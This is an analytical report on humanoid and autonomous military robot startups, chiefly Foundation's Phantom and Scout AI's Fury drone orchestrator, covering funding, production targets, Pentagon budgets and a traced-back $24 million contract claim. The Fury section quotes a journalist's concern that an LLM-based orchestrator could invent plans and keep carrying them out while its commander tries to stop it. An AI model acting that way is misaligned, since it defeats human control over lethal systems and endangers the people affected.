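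Simplify's *Chief Designer*, a job listing that includes a summary of news about Foundation, cites a July 2026 Reuters report that the chipmaker AMD would supply processors for the MK-2. The partnership is some evidence that the project was real, but it doesn't show how much the robot can lift.

The MK-2's launch date also slipped. In spring 2026 The Next Web expected the robot within the month, and in June eWeek expected it later in the year. It had still not made its public debut by mid-November, according to Focal News.

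### From car factories to weapons

Pathak told Asplund that Foundation's first customer would be a carmaker, which he didn't name, with deliveries in April and May 2025. He had toured factories with a co-founder and concluded that many jobs, such as carrying a car bumper, need two hands. A robot with legs could turn more quickly in a crowded aisle than one with wheels. Conventional automation can take 12 to 18 months to install, whereas a humanoid could take over when a worker left. Some of these factories lost their entire workforce every year or two.

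Foundation later claimed that Phantoms had helped build 24,000 vehicles in 2025, according to Simplify. That number measures the output of a factory rather than the robots' share of the work, because a robot that moved one part on an assembly line could be counted as helping to build every vehicle that passed.

Accounts of Foundation's turn to defence differ. Focal News describes a pivot during 2025 that surprised some employees. Pathak told Asplund early that year that he had originally wanted to work only on defence, because he thought the military was the best place to learn how to build cities on other planets. He said the Pentagon's first ideas for the robot were maintenance and logistics, so he broadened the business to factories, which need the same work. The 2024 investor pitch, which covered factories, warehouses and homes, fits Focal News's account better. Both accounts could be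 partly true if Foundation had always wanted military customers but began to promote armed robots only in 2025.

Staff objected to weapons, according to a former employee, who told Focal News that "nobody was comfortable with it" and that at least two people had quit over the change. This is a single anonymous account and doesn't establish how widespread the objections were.

By December 2025 Pathak was openly defending the policy, saying in Assembly Magazine's *Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military* (2025) that refusing to arm robots only sounds virtuous. He expected Phantoms to do surveillance, bring ammunition to soldiers, and search caves or buildings for enemy fighters. Foundation's policy differed from those of Boston Dynamics, which had pledged not to arm its robots, and Figure, a better-funded humanoid company that Pathak said had ruled out defence work.

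A few months later, LeBlanc told Campbell (2026), in *MARCH OF THE MACHINES*, that there was "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers". A longer version of the article, The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), reports that he wanted Phantom to use any weapon a person can.

The argument is appealing because an army can buy another robot but can't replace a dead soldier. It holds only if the robot does the soldier's job well enough that nobody has to follow it in. It also supports any means of removing soldiers from danger, so it favors a humanoid only where a cheaper machine can't do the work. The Next Web points out that the ground robots militaries use have wheels, tracks or four legs, and succeed because they are simple and expendable.

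### Production targets and the money behind them

Foundation planned to build 40 robots in 2025, 10,000 in 2026 and 40,000 in 2027, according to Assembly Magazine. The total of 50,040 roughly matches the better-known target of 50,000 by the end of 2027.

| Year | Target | Multiple of the 2025 target | Average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 40 | 1 | One robot every nine days |
| 2026 | 10,000 | 250 | 27 a day |
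| 2027 | 40,000 | 1,000 | 110 a day |

The plan called for a 250-fold increase in the first year alone, not over two years as The Next Web reported. For comparison, Unitree sold 5,500 humanoids in 2025. Goldman Sachs expected global shipments of 50,000 to 100,000 in 2026, so Foundation would have needed 10% to 20% of the market in its first year of mass production. At 29 powered joints per robot, it would also have needed 290,000 actuators, built around precision gears of its own design.

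Foundation had raised about $21 million by spring 2026, according to The Next Web. That is $420 per robot for 50,000 robots, or enough to buy 140 Phantoms at the reported price of about $150,000 each. Building a robot should cost less than its price, but even at $50,000 each, a third of the reported price, the 10,000 robots planned for 2026 would have cost $500 million.

That was also the amount Foundation was trying to raise, at a valuation of more than $3 billion. In 2025 it had sought $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to The Information, as cited by Robots and Startups' *Why a SPAC for Agility makes sense*. Foundation needed more cash because it preferred to lease Phantoms, at about $100,000 a year, and would have to pay for each robot before most of the income arrived. In October 2026 it failed to pay its staff on time.

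Pathak responded to doubts about funding by telling Asplund that too much money ruins hardware companies before they ship a product, and that Tesla had raised only $100 million before it delivered its first Roadster. The comparison supports starting small, but Tesla sold only about 2,450 Roadsters over several years and needed far more capital before it could make cars by the tens of thousands.

The 40 robots for 2025 were also a target, and neither Assembly Magazine nor The Next Web reports how many were finished. By June 2026, eWeek was describing a plan to make "thousands" that year. Simplify's summary mentions a factory planned for October 2026, with a target of 5,000 robots a year. If that were its only factory, Foundation could make about 5,000 robots in 2027, an eighth of its original target for that year. The summary still lists 50,000 for "next year", ten times the factory's planned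 annual output.

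## Scout AI and the Pentagon's spending on ground robots, 2025 to 2026

Scout AI, the other startup in Semafor's report, sells software that drives and coordinates other manufacturers' vehicles and drones, whereas Foundation planned to build tens of thousands of robots itself. Scout doesn't make a humanoid or a robot dog, so its progress is poor evidence of whether legged robots are ready for war. But both companies sell to the Pentagon, and the Army has published an award to Scout, so Scout is a useful comparison for Foundation's claim.

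### Funding and first contracts

Colby Adcock and Collin Otis founded Scout AI in August 2024, four months after Foundation began. The company is based in Sunnyvale, California, with Adcock as chief executive and Otis as chief technology officer. Adcock came from private equity. According to Scout AI's launch announcement (2025), he also sat on the board of Figure, the humanoid maker that Pathak said had ruled out defence work.

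Scout AI announced its plans on 16 April 2025, along with its first $15 million in funding and two Pentagon contracts. Defense One's *Robot maker emerges from stealth with $15M in seed capital* (2025) described it as a maker of both vehicles and software. A year later, Washington Technology's *Scout AI fetches $100M in Series A capital* (2026) called it a software developer. The later description fits the company's argument, in Scout AI's *Our Mission*, that robots are rare today because they lack intelligence, not because the hardware is bad. The same page gives the company's goal as enabling "the largest robot army in the world".

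On 29 April 2026, Scout AI announced that it had raised another $100 million in a round led by Align Ventures and Draper Associates. The venture arm of Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, invested in both rounds. Scout AI had 34 employees and did not need to build a factory. Its total of $115 million was more than five times what Foundation had raised by that spring.

Scout AI booked $11 million in Pentagon contracts in its first year, according to a company announcement that Intelligence Community News republished. "Booked" usually means signed, so the figure may include money the government had not yet obligated. Scout AI was also one of 20 winners of xTechOverWatch, an Army competition for technology close to military use. Foundation's reported $24 million would be more than twice Scout AI's first-year total.

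### How Fury turns an order into movement

Fury is a family of vision-language-action models. As Flaherty explains in *Swarm control*, developers build such a model by taking one that already connects pictures with words and training it further on recordings from robots. Each recording combines an instruction, the camera video and the robot's own data, such as its speed and steering angle. After enough examples, the model can handle new instructions and new scenes.

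Scout AI puts a planning layer, the Fury Orchestrator, above the software that runs each vehicle. A mission goes roughly as follows, by the account that Scout AI (2026) published with its demonstration, although the truck and the crossroads in this example are invented:

1. The commander gives the Orchestrator a goal in ordinary language, such as finding a truck near a crossroads.
2. The Orchestrator drafts a plan. A ground vehicle will carry equipment to the edge of a wood while two drones search different roads.
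3. The commander approves the plan, and only then does the mission start.
4. The Orchestrator gives each machine its own task and writes the commands for it.
5. The machines send back video, their positions and their condition. If one drone finds the truck, the Orchestrator can send the second drone to join it and tell the ground vehicle to wait.
6. The Orchestrator reports the result. After an attack, this includes an assessment of the damage.

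The fourth step lets Fury work with other companies' machines. Each type of drone accepts its own set of commands, so the Orchestrator reads the manufacturer's documentation and writes commands in JSON, a text format in which every value has a label, such as "altitude: 60". It doesn't replace the drone's existing flight controller, so the language model doesn't have to keep the drone level. In principle, adding a new type of drone then requires its manual rather than months of programming.

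A fixed format also makes some mistakes easy to catch. Ordinary software can reject a command that lacks an altitude or sends a drone above its limit, but it can't detect a command to follow the wrong truck, because that command has the same format as a correct one.

The vehicles need their own fast models because a ground vehicle moving at 10 metres per second covers five metres during a half-second delay, enough to hit a tree. Scout AI introduced a lighter and faster model for NOMAD, a small unmanned ground vehicle from an engineering arm of the racing team Hendrick Motorsports, Defense and Munitions reported. The computer hardware was also more than 90% smaller than before. The companies say NOMAD can drive beyond the operator's line of sight or follow a soldier at a safe distance. Scout AI also used a Hendrick vehicle for its Army competition entry.

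Older military autonomy relies mostly on rules that engineers write by hand, which New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* compares to elaborate flowcharts. A flowchart fails when a situation doesn't match any branch, such as when a bridge on the planned route has collapsed. A model like Fury may find another way across. But it is harder to test than a flowchart, whose branches engineers can read and check one by one. Nobody can list in advance everything a large model might do, so the Army has to judge it mainly by trying it many times.

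Fury relies mostly on cameras, as Phantom does. Unlike radar and lidar, cameras give off no signal that an enemy can detect, but they work poorly in smoke and darkness.

### The demonstration of February 2026

On 18 February 2026, Scout AI released a video of Fury controlling one ground vehicle and several drones in central California. A commander set the goal and approved the plan. One drone identified the target vehicle, and Fury redirected the others and arranged the next steps. The drones destroyed the target, and Fury assessed the damage. The company says that it used real machines on terrain similar to what soldiers would face, and that nobody scripted the movements or steered by hand.

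The company's descriptions of the human role vary in emphasis. In February, it said a human operator stayed "in the loop for supervision". In April, apparently referring to the same event, it advertised a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission". Both can be accurate if the commander approved the plan, watched, and could have stopped the attack. The February announcement mentions approval of the plan but not a separate approval just before the strike. The distinction between the two matters a lot under the rules for autonomous weapons.

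The video shows that the system could complete such a mission at least once, but it is weak evidence of reliability because Scout AI chose what to publish and didn't give the number of attempts or failures. If a mission had five steps in a row and each worked 95% of the time, the whole mission would succeed only about 77% of the time, yet a company could easily film a good run. In the announcement, Scout AI also claims that Fury works when communications are poor, but it doesn't describe any jamming during the demonstration.

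New Atlas's writer was interested but doubtful, worrying that a system built like an office chatbot might "wander off into fantasy land", inventing plans and insisting on carrying them out while its commander shouted at it to stop. This is one journalist's opinion, not a test result, but it does identify the most serious risk in the design, because an error in the Orchestrator's plan can affect every vehicle at once. The approval step offers much less protection against a sensible plan based on a drone's mistaken identification than against an absurd one.

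### The Army's self-driving infantry vehicles

On 27 August 2025, the Army announced prototype agreements with three companies to make an existing infantry vehicle drive itself. The companies were Scout AI, Overland AI of Seattle, and Forterra of Clarksburg, Maryland, an older firm previously called Robotic Research. The three agreements were worth about $15.5 million in total, according to John (2025) in *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*, or an average of a little over $5 million each.

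The vehicle is the Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light, open truck that carries up to nine soldiers. It is based on a Chevrolet pickup and uses about 90% commercial parts, according to Army Recognition. If the truck can drive itself, the soldier at the wheel can watch for the enemy, or the squad can send the truck back for ammunition with nobody in it.

Off-road driving is hard for software in different ways from city driving. There is less traffic, but there are no lane markings and often no road. Tall grass and tree stumps can both look like obstacles on camera, and software that can't tell them apart will either stop the truck too often to be useful or eventually hit a stump.

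Colonel Ken Bernier, the Army's project manager, said the effort would let the Army assess how reliable commercial autonomy was and whether it had "real operational value" for soldiers, Breaking Defense reported. So the Army was paying for this assessment and had not yet decided to buy the technology.

Scout AI (2025) announced that after its 16-month agreement, the Army "may procure units up to $150 million in contract value". That ceiling is about 29 times an average share of the $15.5 million, and the Army does not have to spend any of it.

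Scout AI said Textron Systems, an established defence manufacturer, would lead the work of fitting the system to the vehicles. Another company, Edge Case Research, would independently check the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The government made the awards through the National Advanced Mobility Consortium, according to Overland AI (2025). Consortium deals can be hard to trace. GAO found federal records of such deals that named the consortium's manager instead of the company doing the work. For these awards, the Army published the companies' names, so readers can identify them without relying on the database or the startups.

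The companies were due to deliver prototypes for soldiers to try in May 2026. The Army doesn't appear to have published any results or confirmed that the trials took place on time. Sixteen months from the award runs to the end of December 2026, so in early December the Army probably could not yet place a larger order with Scout AI. The Army's August 2026 awards for infantry supply vehicles and the Marine Corps' production contract in June were separate from this effort.

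Investors committed money before the results were known. Overland AI raised $100 million in February 2026 in a round led by the venture firm 8VC. It planned to double its capacity to make its own off-road vehicle and a kit that automates other vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Overland AI Raises $100 Million to Help Boost Military Robot Use* (2026). Together, Overland AI and Scout AI raised $200 million in the first four months of the year, about 13 times the value of the Army's three agreements. The investments may turn out well, but they mostly reflect hopes of future orders.

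### What the Pentagon budgets for autonomy

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027, which runs from October 2026 to September 2027, made those hopes easier to understand. It included more than $74 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons, three times the 2026 level, according to ExecutiveGov.

Most of it was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in 2025. Late that year the group absorbed Replicator, a 2023 initiative to supply large numbers of cheap, expendable drones to counter China. Replicator had struggled without a permanent home or steady funding, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026), citing a budget document, reported that the group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and that the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027.

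This 242-fold increase greatly exaggerates the growth in spending on robots. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates and expands" oversight, and put the total for all unmanned efforts at $53.6 billion, including purchases, training and maintenance. Much of that work was previously funded through other budgets. The wider drone total tripled, which is still very fast growth but better reflects the real increase.

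The group's funding was also far from certain. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that most of its planned budget depended on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget measure that the Senate can pass with a simple majority, separately from the annual spending bills. Fiscal 2027 has begun, but there doesn't appear to be a published figure for how much Congress has given the group for the year.

Ground robots get a small part of this spending. The clearest breakdown is from June 2025, when Pentagon officials told reporters that the fiscal 2026 request contained $13.4 billion for autonomy. The request included $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels and about $730 million for underwater vehicles. Autonomous ground vehicles accounted for $210 million, or 1.6% of the total. Most of the rest was for software. The headline totals for 2027 don't list ground robots separately.

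The $24 million that Semafor reported looks very different depending on the comparison:

| Compared with | Amount | $24 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Army's three self-driving vehicle agreements, 2025 | $15.5 million | 155% |
| Autonomous ground vehicles, fiscal 2026 request | $210 million | 11% |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, fiscal 2026 funding | $225.9 million | 11% |
| All autonomy, fiscal 2026 request | $13.4 billion | 0.18% |
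| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, fiscal 2027 request | $54.6 billion | 0.04% |
| Drones and counter-drone weapons, fiscal 2027 request | Over $74 billion | 0.03% |

The Pentagon could therefore afford the deal many times over, but it would be a large one for ground robots. One startup with an unproven humanoid would have received a ninth as much as the whole 2026 request for autonomous ground vehicles, and one and a half times what three companies received for self-driving trucks.

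None of these headline totals has a line for humanoids or legged robots. The detailed budget books contain thousands of entries, however, and could include a small project. A general research line could also fund a humanoid, just as a research and testing budget funded the armed robot dogs for Special Operations Command.

### Other contracts for legged robots

Ghost Robotics and Skyborne have the clearest recent Pentagon business in legged robots. The record for humanoids is mainly research. For example, the Navy money for IHMC and Boardwalk's Nadia paid for experiments rather than machines for troops.

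Two older contracts, both with Boston Dynamics, are closer in size to Foundation's reported deal. In 2010, DARPA awarded the company $32 million to develop LS3, a four-legged robot for carrying loads that Marines later found too noisy. In 2012, DARPA awarded it $10.9 million for a set of identical humanoids, which became the Atlas robots that IHMC and several other teams used in the DARPA Robotics Challenge.

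These contracts make a $24 million deal for a legged robot more plausible, since the Pentagon has paid such sums before. But DARPA exists to fund risky research, and it chose a company with nearly two decades of work on legged machines. Neither contract led to a regular military purchase. Even if the Pentagon agreed to pay Foundation $24 million, it was most likely paying for development, judging by these earlier contracts.

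### New managers and a new command

The Pentagon kept changing who was in charge of robots while startups were looking for orders. In July 2026, it put a single manager in charge of most unmanned systems, including all autonomous ground vehicles, most robot boats, and the software for autonomy and swarms, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Underwater vehicles stayed partly with the admiral responsible for submarines. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, became the main contact for industry.

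The Pentagon's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* also gave the manager direction of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's programmes and funding, but left the group's staff where they were. In theory, companies can now sell ground robots more easily because they no longer need a separate sponsor in each service. But a single office that doubts legged robots could also keep them out of several services at once.

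On 30 September, at the Marine base in Quantico, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that it would work on autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services. A memo of 1 October ordered the Army's vice chief of staff to create the Army's own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026).

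Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader, has taken leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit to lead the project to create the joint command. In a 30 November memo, West and his deputy, Max Strasiser, described its mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

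Humanoids have difficulty meeting the standard of cost exchange, which compares what each side spends to destroy the other's equipment. If an enemy drone costing $1,000 destroys a Phantom at its reported price of $150,000, the enemy wins the exchange by 150 to one. A cheap wheeled cart does far better, so a humanoid would have to justify its price in jobs that need hands or legs, such as opening doors and climbing ladders.

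The November memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, which would put the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters. The Pentagon was to send guidance to the services on careers in robotics by 4 December 2026, discuss the command's buying powers with Congress by the end of that month, and send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. A new command of this type needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

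## The $24 million figure, from first claim to federal records

Federal records list a Navy contract worth up to $24.8 million for a humanoid robot, but it is with IHMC, not Foundation. IHMC is a non-profit institute in Florida that works with Foundation's subsidiary, Boardwalk Robotics. By December 2025 the Navy had committed only about $1.3 million. It is uncertain whether this contract is the source of the $24 million in Semafor's report, because Foundation doesn't appear to have published a list of the contracts it counts towards that figure.

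### From several research contracts to one new deal

In 2025, NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers* described Foundation as "actively seeking contracts" with the Pentagon. Foundation had inherited some small contracts when it bought Boardwalk, but it was still looking for work under its own name.

The first large figure came from NBC Bay Area, a local television station. It reviewed federal contracting data and found at least $18 million in contracts with the Army, Air Force and Navy, according to eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (2026), published on 26 February. TIME magazine's reporter, Campbell, was at Foundation's headquarters that same week and put the total at $24 million in an article that was online by 11 March, the earliest known appearance of the figure.

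NBC's total was a minimum, so both numbers could be right. The $6 million gap more likely arose because the two reports counted different things. The 90-day delay in publishing Pentagon contracts is a less likely explanation. NBC would have missed anything signed after late November 2025, but contracts signed before TIME's article would have appeared by early June, and a records check in November 2026 found none about the size of the gap in the names of Foundation or Boardwalk. De Boer's *SF Startup Pitches Trump on Militarizing Humanoid Robots* gave a third, lower total of $10 million in defence contracts.

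Reports after TIME's article repeated the $24 million figure but described it differently. TIME had described several research contracts with three military services. Semafor called the $24 million a deal, and on 23 April Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* presented it as a single recent contract for Phantom.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Wording |
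|---|---|---|
| 26 February | eWeek, citing NBC Bay Area | "at least $18 million in military contracts" |
| By 11 March | Campbell | "research contracts worth a combined $24 million" |
| 3 April | Semafor | "a $24 million deal with the Pentagon" |
| 23 April | Fox Business | "recently secured the $24 million contract" |
| April, on air | Fox Business anchor Maria Bartiromo, quoted by Focal News | "just secured a $24 million contract with the Pentagon" |
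| 17 November | Wilkins | "a $24 million contract in place" |

If Bartiromo meant the same $24 million as TIME, Foundation had not "just" secured it, because the figure had been public for six weeks. A second contract for the same amount is possible but very unlikely, and it would have appeared in the database by late July.

Other outlets and databases then repeated the claim. *Pentagon Awards $24M Contract for AI-Enabled Humanoid Military Robots* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, presented the award as fact. The entry is labeled as AI-generated and warns that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. Dozens of articles with the same number add little evidence if they all trace back to one unexplained total.

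### What the November check found

On 14 November 2026, Focal News reported that federal spending records showed no $24 million contract with Foundation. Boardwalk held four contracts worth a total of $3.22 million. The check came more than six months after the Fox Business broadcast, well beyond the 90-day delay, so the absence of a record is strong evidence that Foundation had no standard prime contract of that size.

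Focal News doesn't break down the $3.22 million, but other sources describe three awards to Boardwalk:

| Award | Agency | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SupplyBot, a humanoid for resupplying soldiers | Army | $111,359 | October 2020 to October 2021 |
| Handler, software for recognising and grasping objects | NASA | $156,499 | 2023 |
| An SBIR research award | Air Force | About $1.8 million | Before Foundation bought Boardwalk in 2024 |

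The Army details come from Inknowvation's *SupplyBot*, a listing of small-business research awards, and the NASA details come from the government's award page, *Handler*. The Army and NASA awards were both Phase I. The Next Web reported that the Air Force award was among the contracts Foundation inherited. That award was probably Phase II, because its value is close to the top of the Pentagon's usual range for that phase.

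The three awards add up to about $2.07 million. If all three are among the four that Focal News counted, the fourth is worth about $1.15 million. But Focal News may have left out the Army project, which ended in 2021 and might not appear in a search for current contracts. The NASA award did not come from the Pentagon.

These contracts are weak evidence of what the Pentagon thinks of Phantom, because the Army chose SupplyBot three and a half years before Foundation existed and paid a different team for a different robot. Foundation can still fairly mention the contracts, since they came with a company it bought.

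### The Navy's contract with IHMC

The large contract is called "SquadBot V3: High Performance Humanoid for Urban Outdoor Operations". The Office of Naval Research, which funds science and technology for the Navy and Marine Corps, signed it with IHMC on 21 August 2025. That was eight months before the April 2026 broadcast, not a year before, as Focal News reports.

HigherGov, a commercial site that compiles federal contract records, lists the contract's terms. IHMC won it through an open call for long-range research proposals. The Navy reimburses the institute's costs but pays no profit. The first period ran for one year, to 20 August 2026.

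| Part of the contract | Amount | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | $24,817,299 | 100% |
| Obligated to IHMC | $1,255,777 | 5% |
| Work the Navy could still order | $23,561,522 | 95% |

The federal entry, last changed on 17 December 2025, still lists an obligation of $1.26 million. The rest depends on options, which are further work that the Navy can choose to order. The options are worth almost 19 times as much as the first year's work, but the contract has the same end date with or without them. Either somebody left out the later dates or one of the amounts is wrong.

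Federal records give little support to the idea that Foundation is earning the $24 million as IHMC's subcontractor. The contract requires a subcontracting plan, so IHMC may have intended to share the work, and Boardwalk would be an obvious candidate. However, the entry lists no subcontracts. That isn't conclusive, because subcontract records are patchy, but the amount committed is better evidence. Even if IHMC had passed on every dollar the Navy had committed by December 2025, Foundation would have received $1.26 million, about a twentieth of the reported amount.

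The contract also doesn't fit the claim that Foundation's total included an SBIR Phase III award. The Navy's record doesn't classify IHMC as a small business, and IHMC won the work in open competition, while agencies normally use Phase III awards to avoid a new competition. If Foundation or Boardwalk has a Phase III award, it is probably a separate contract. None of the reports that mention a Phase III award gives its contract number, its amount or the office that signed it.

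A Phase III award doesn't put a company on a list of approved suppliers or certify its robot. Campbell's claim that Phase III effectively made Foundation an approved military vendor, which The Next Web repeated, therefore overstates what the term means. Foundation would most likely qualify for a Phase III award through Boardwalk's earlier research.

### Where the number could have come from

The known contracts can be added up in several ways, and none of them gives exactly $24 million.

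| What is counted | Total | Share of $24 million |
|---|---|---|
| Boardwalk's four contracts | $3.22 million | 13% |
| Boardwalk's four, plus the Navy's obligation to IHMC | $4.48 million | 19% |
| IHMC's contract at its ceiling | $24.82 million | 103% |
| Boardwalk's four, plus IHMC's ceiling | $28.04 million | 117% |

The $24 million may be the sum of several contracts. TIME's original wording and NBC's finding of contracts with the same three services both support this reading. The Deep Dive's *Corruption In Plain Sight*, an April 2026 article on the controversy, also concluded that the figure appeared to combine several research contracts. But subtracting Boardwalk's $3.22 million leaves about $20.8 million unaccounted for.

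Some of the missing money could be in other-transaction agreements, which are often missing from the public spending database. One large prototype agreement would fill the gap, and the November check could easily have missed it. But the press reports describe research contracts and SBIR awards, and none mentions a prototype agreement. NBC also found its $18 million in federal contracting data, which suggests that a reporter who counted more broadly could find most of the money there.

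**The figure may be a partner's contract counted as Foundation's.** IHMC's $24.8 million contract is close to the right size, pays for a humanoid, and was about half a year old when TIME's article appeared. Foundation may have regarded IHMC's work as part of a joint programme, or somebody may have confused IHMC with Boardwalk, since both are in Pensacola and have worked on the same robots. But $24.8 million would normally round to $25 million, and IHMC's is a single Navy contract, whereas TIME described a combined total from the Army, Navy and Air Force. Adding Boardwalk's own contracts would bring the total to $28 million.

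**The $24 million may be a contract ceiling presented as income.** This is compatible with either of the other explanations. If IHMC's contract is the source, the figure is 19 times what the Navy had committed by December 2025. Boardwalk's contracts may also have ceilings well above $3.22 million, since Focal News doesn't say which kind of total it used.

NBC's $18 million is hard to reconcile with these figures. It is more than five times Boardwalk's total, so it can't consist only of the contracts in the November check unless the two counts used very different measures. It is less than IHMC's ceiling, so NBC probably didn't count that contract at full value either. The difference could come from older IHMC contracts, including Navy money for Nadia, the humanoid that IHMC and Boardwalk built together, or from higher ceilings on Boardwalk's contracts. eWeek's account of NBC's investigation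 doesn't list the contracts, so either explanation is possible.

The closest thing to an explanation in the press is that Foundation acquired the contracts when it bought Boardwalk. The Next Web says this about some of the contracts, and Wilkins applied it to the whole $24 million three days after Focal News reported the records check. If Focal News's total is complete, the purchase can account for $3.22 million at most. It can't account for IHMC's contract, because Foundation didn't buy IHMC and the Navy signed that contract the year after the Boardwalk purchase.

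The records therefore don't show where the figure came from. Most likely, somebody counted partners' contracts, contract ceilings or both, since no published search has identified anything near $18 million in committed money for Foundation and Boardwalk. A large unreported agreement would overturn this inference. Foundation could clear this up by publishing the contract numbers.

The evidence is much firmer on the narrower claim viewers heard in April, that the Pentagon had just given Foundation a single $24 million contract. The public record contains no sign of such an award.

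### What the contracts pay for

None of the official descriptions mentions firing a weapon. The title of the SquadBot contract refers only to a humanoid working outdoors in cities, and the Navy classifies the work as applied research. In the SupplyBot proposal, Boardwalk offered to develop a humanoid that could bring supplies to soldiers where ordinary ground vehicles can't go. Handler was software to help a robot recognise an object, plan a movement and grasp the object. It relied on affordance templates, which are stored descriptions of how a robot can use a type of object, such as where to grip a valve and which way to turn it.

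Press accounts of Foundation's contracts are broadly similar. According to eWeek, the deals NBC found covered research, logistics and equipment manufacturing. Gizmodo's *The Killer Robots Have an Eric Trump Problem*, a commentary on a July 2026 Wired report about Foundation, described the work as inspection, logistics and weapons handling for several branches of the military. It said the contracts weren't for lethal uses. In Hiru News' *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*, a republished BBC article, Pathak said in June that the American pilot project involved handling weapons but not firing them.

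Handling could mean carrying a rifle to a soldier or moving ammunition from a truck. A robot that does this well has some of the skills needed to fire a gun, such as a firm grip and steady arms. It would still need to aim, cope with recoil and tell an enemy from a civilian, and there is no sign that these contracts pay for any of that.

Several reports nevertheless connected the $24 million with breaching defended buildings. In April, Fox Business described the contract as being for robots designed to breach enemy sites, and The Next Web wrote that the $24 million was for testing such robots. This seems to come from a misreading of TIME's article. Campbell gave the total for the research contracts, then added that Foundation was also due to begin tests with a Marine Corps course on methods of entry. Phantoms would learn to place explosives on doors so that Marines could stay further back.

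No public contract appears to cover the Marine tests. The tests may not need one, because a military unit can try a machine that a company lends it. Such a trial would be useful to Foundation, but it would be weaker evidence of demand than a contract, since the Marines would risk little money.

### Eric Trump and the charge of corruption

The broadcast attracted attention partly because Eric Trump, a son of President Trump and an executive at the family company, was promoting the contract. He appeared with Pathak as Foundation's chief strategy adviser. According to The Deep Dive, TIME had described him in March 2026 as an investor in Foundation and its newly appointed adviser. A July news item in Simplify's summary dates his investment to early 2026. The size of the investment doesn't appear to be public.

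Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the deal "corruption in plain sight". She wrote that Eric Trump had gone on Fox to brag about winning "ANOTHER multimillion-dollar contract from the Trump administration", and asked whether the Pentagon had become a cash machine for the president's children.

Eric Trump had said on the programme that he invested because the United States was under pressure to surpass China in robotics. He said he had seen the robots in action and thought they could reshape military operations. These remarks don't address the conflict of interest. The Deep Dive pointed out that awarding Phase III work without a new competition is legally routine, and said the real controversy was whether a president's son should promote defence work that his father's administration pays for.

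Warren's accusation can mean that Eric Trump's position won Foundation the contracts, or that he stands to profit from decisions made by his father's government. The award dates are useful for testing the first claim:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Army signs SupplyBot contract with Boardwalk | October 2020 |
| NASA funds Boardwalk's Handler | 2023 |
| Foundation begins, then buys Boardwalk | 2024 |
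| Navy signs SquadBot contract with IHMC | August 2025 |
| Eric Trump invests, according to Simplify | Early 2026 |
| TIME reports his appointment as adviser | March 2026 |
| He promotes the $24 million contract on Fox Business | April 2026 |

Every contract with a known date came before his reported investment. The Air Force award did too, if Foundation inherited it in 2024 as The Next Web reported. His appointment can't have caused awards already made. Warren and Fox Business both treated the $24 million as a new award to Foundation. If there was no such award, Fox Business was wrong to announce it and Warren was wrong about that contract.

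Foundation could still have received the Phase III award after Eric Trump became involved, because the award has no public date. As an investor, he could also have had informal contact with the company before anyone announced his involvement, although there is no evidence that he did. Some of the Navy's decisions about the remaining $23.6 million for SquadBot come after his appointment, though IHMC would be the direct beneficiary.

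By February 2026, Foundation was talking to Trump administration officials about arming its robots, according to eWeek. In *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (2026), a Fox News article republished in August, Pathak said the company was in talks with the Air Force, Navy, Army and Department of Homeland Security. "We're starting to negotiate contracts," he said. He may have meant additional contracts, so the remark doesn't disprove the earlier claims. But it would be an odd thing to say if the Air Force, Navy and Army were all already paying Foundation substantial sums. Homeland Security told Fox News that it had no pilots or active prime contracts with the company.

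The second form of the accusation doesn't depend on who won the contracts. An investor can profit when a company's valuation rises, and Foundation was trying to raise $500 million that spring. A reported Pentagon contract could help the company attract new investors even if the government had committed very little money. Eric Trump therefore had a financial interest in the announcement whether or not he influenced the awards.

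Foundation is also a small part of a wider dispute about the president's sons. Gizmodo reported an estimate by Democrats on the House oversight committee that companies in which the sons had invested or taken roles had received more than $725 million in federal loans, grants and awards since their father returned to office. The full $24 million would be about 3% of that. Gizmodo also cited a Washington Post count of $3.2 billion in direct government business after the sons invested, plus $3.1 billion in contract options. These totals measure different things, and the government may never spend the money in the options, as with the SquadBot ceiling.

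Some of the other deals are easier to identify. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Unusual Machines, a drone company backed by Donald Trump Jr., had won an Army contract for 3,500 drone motors and other components, according to The Deep Dive. The Army planned to order another 20,000 parts the following year. The public accounts of Foundation's $24 million lack all three of the details given here: a named company, a buyer and a quantity of goods.

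## What Phantom has been shown to do, from Ukraine to the firing range

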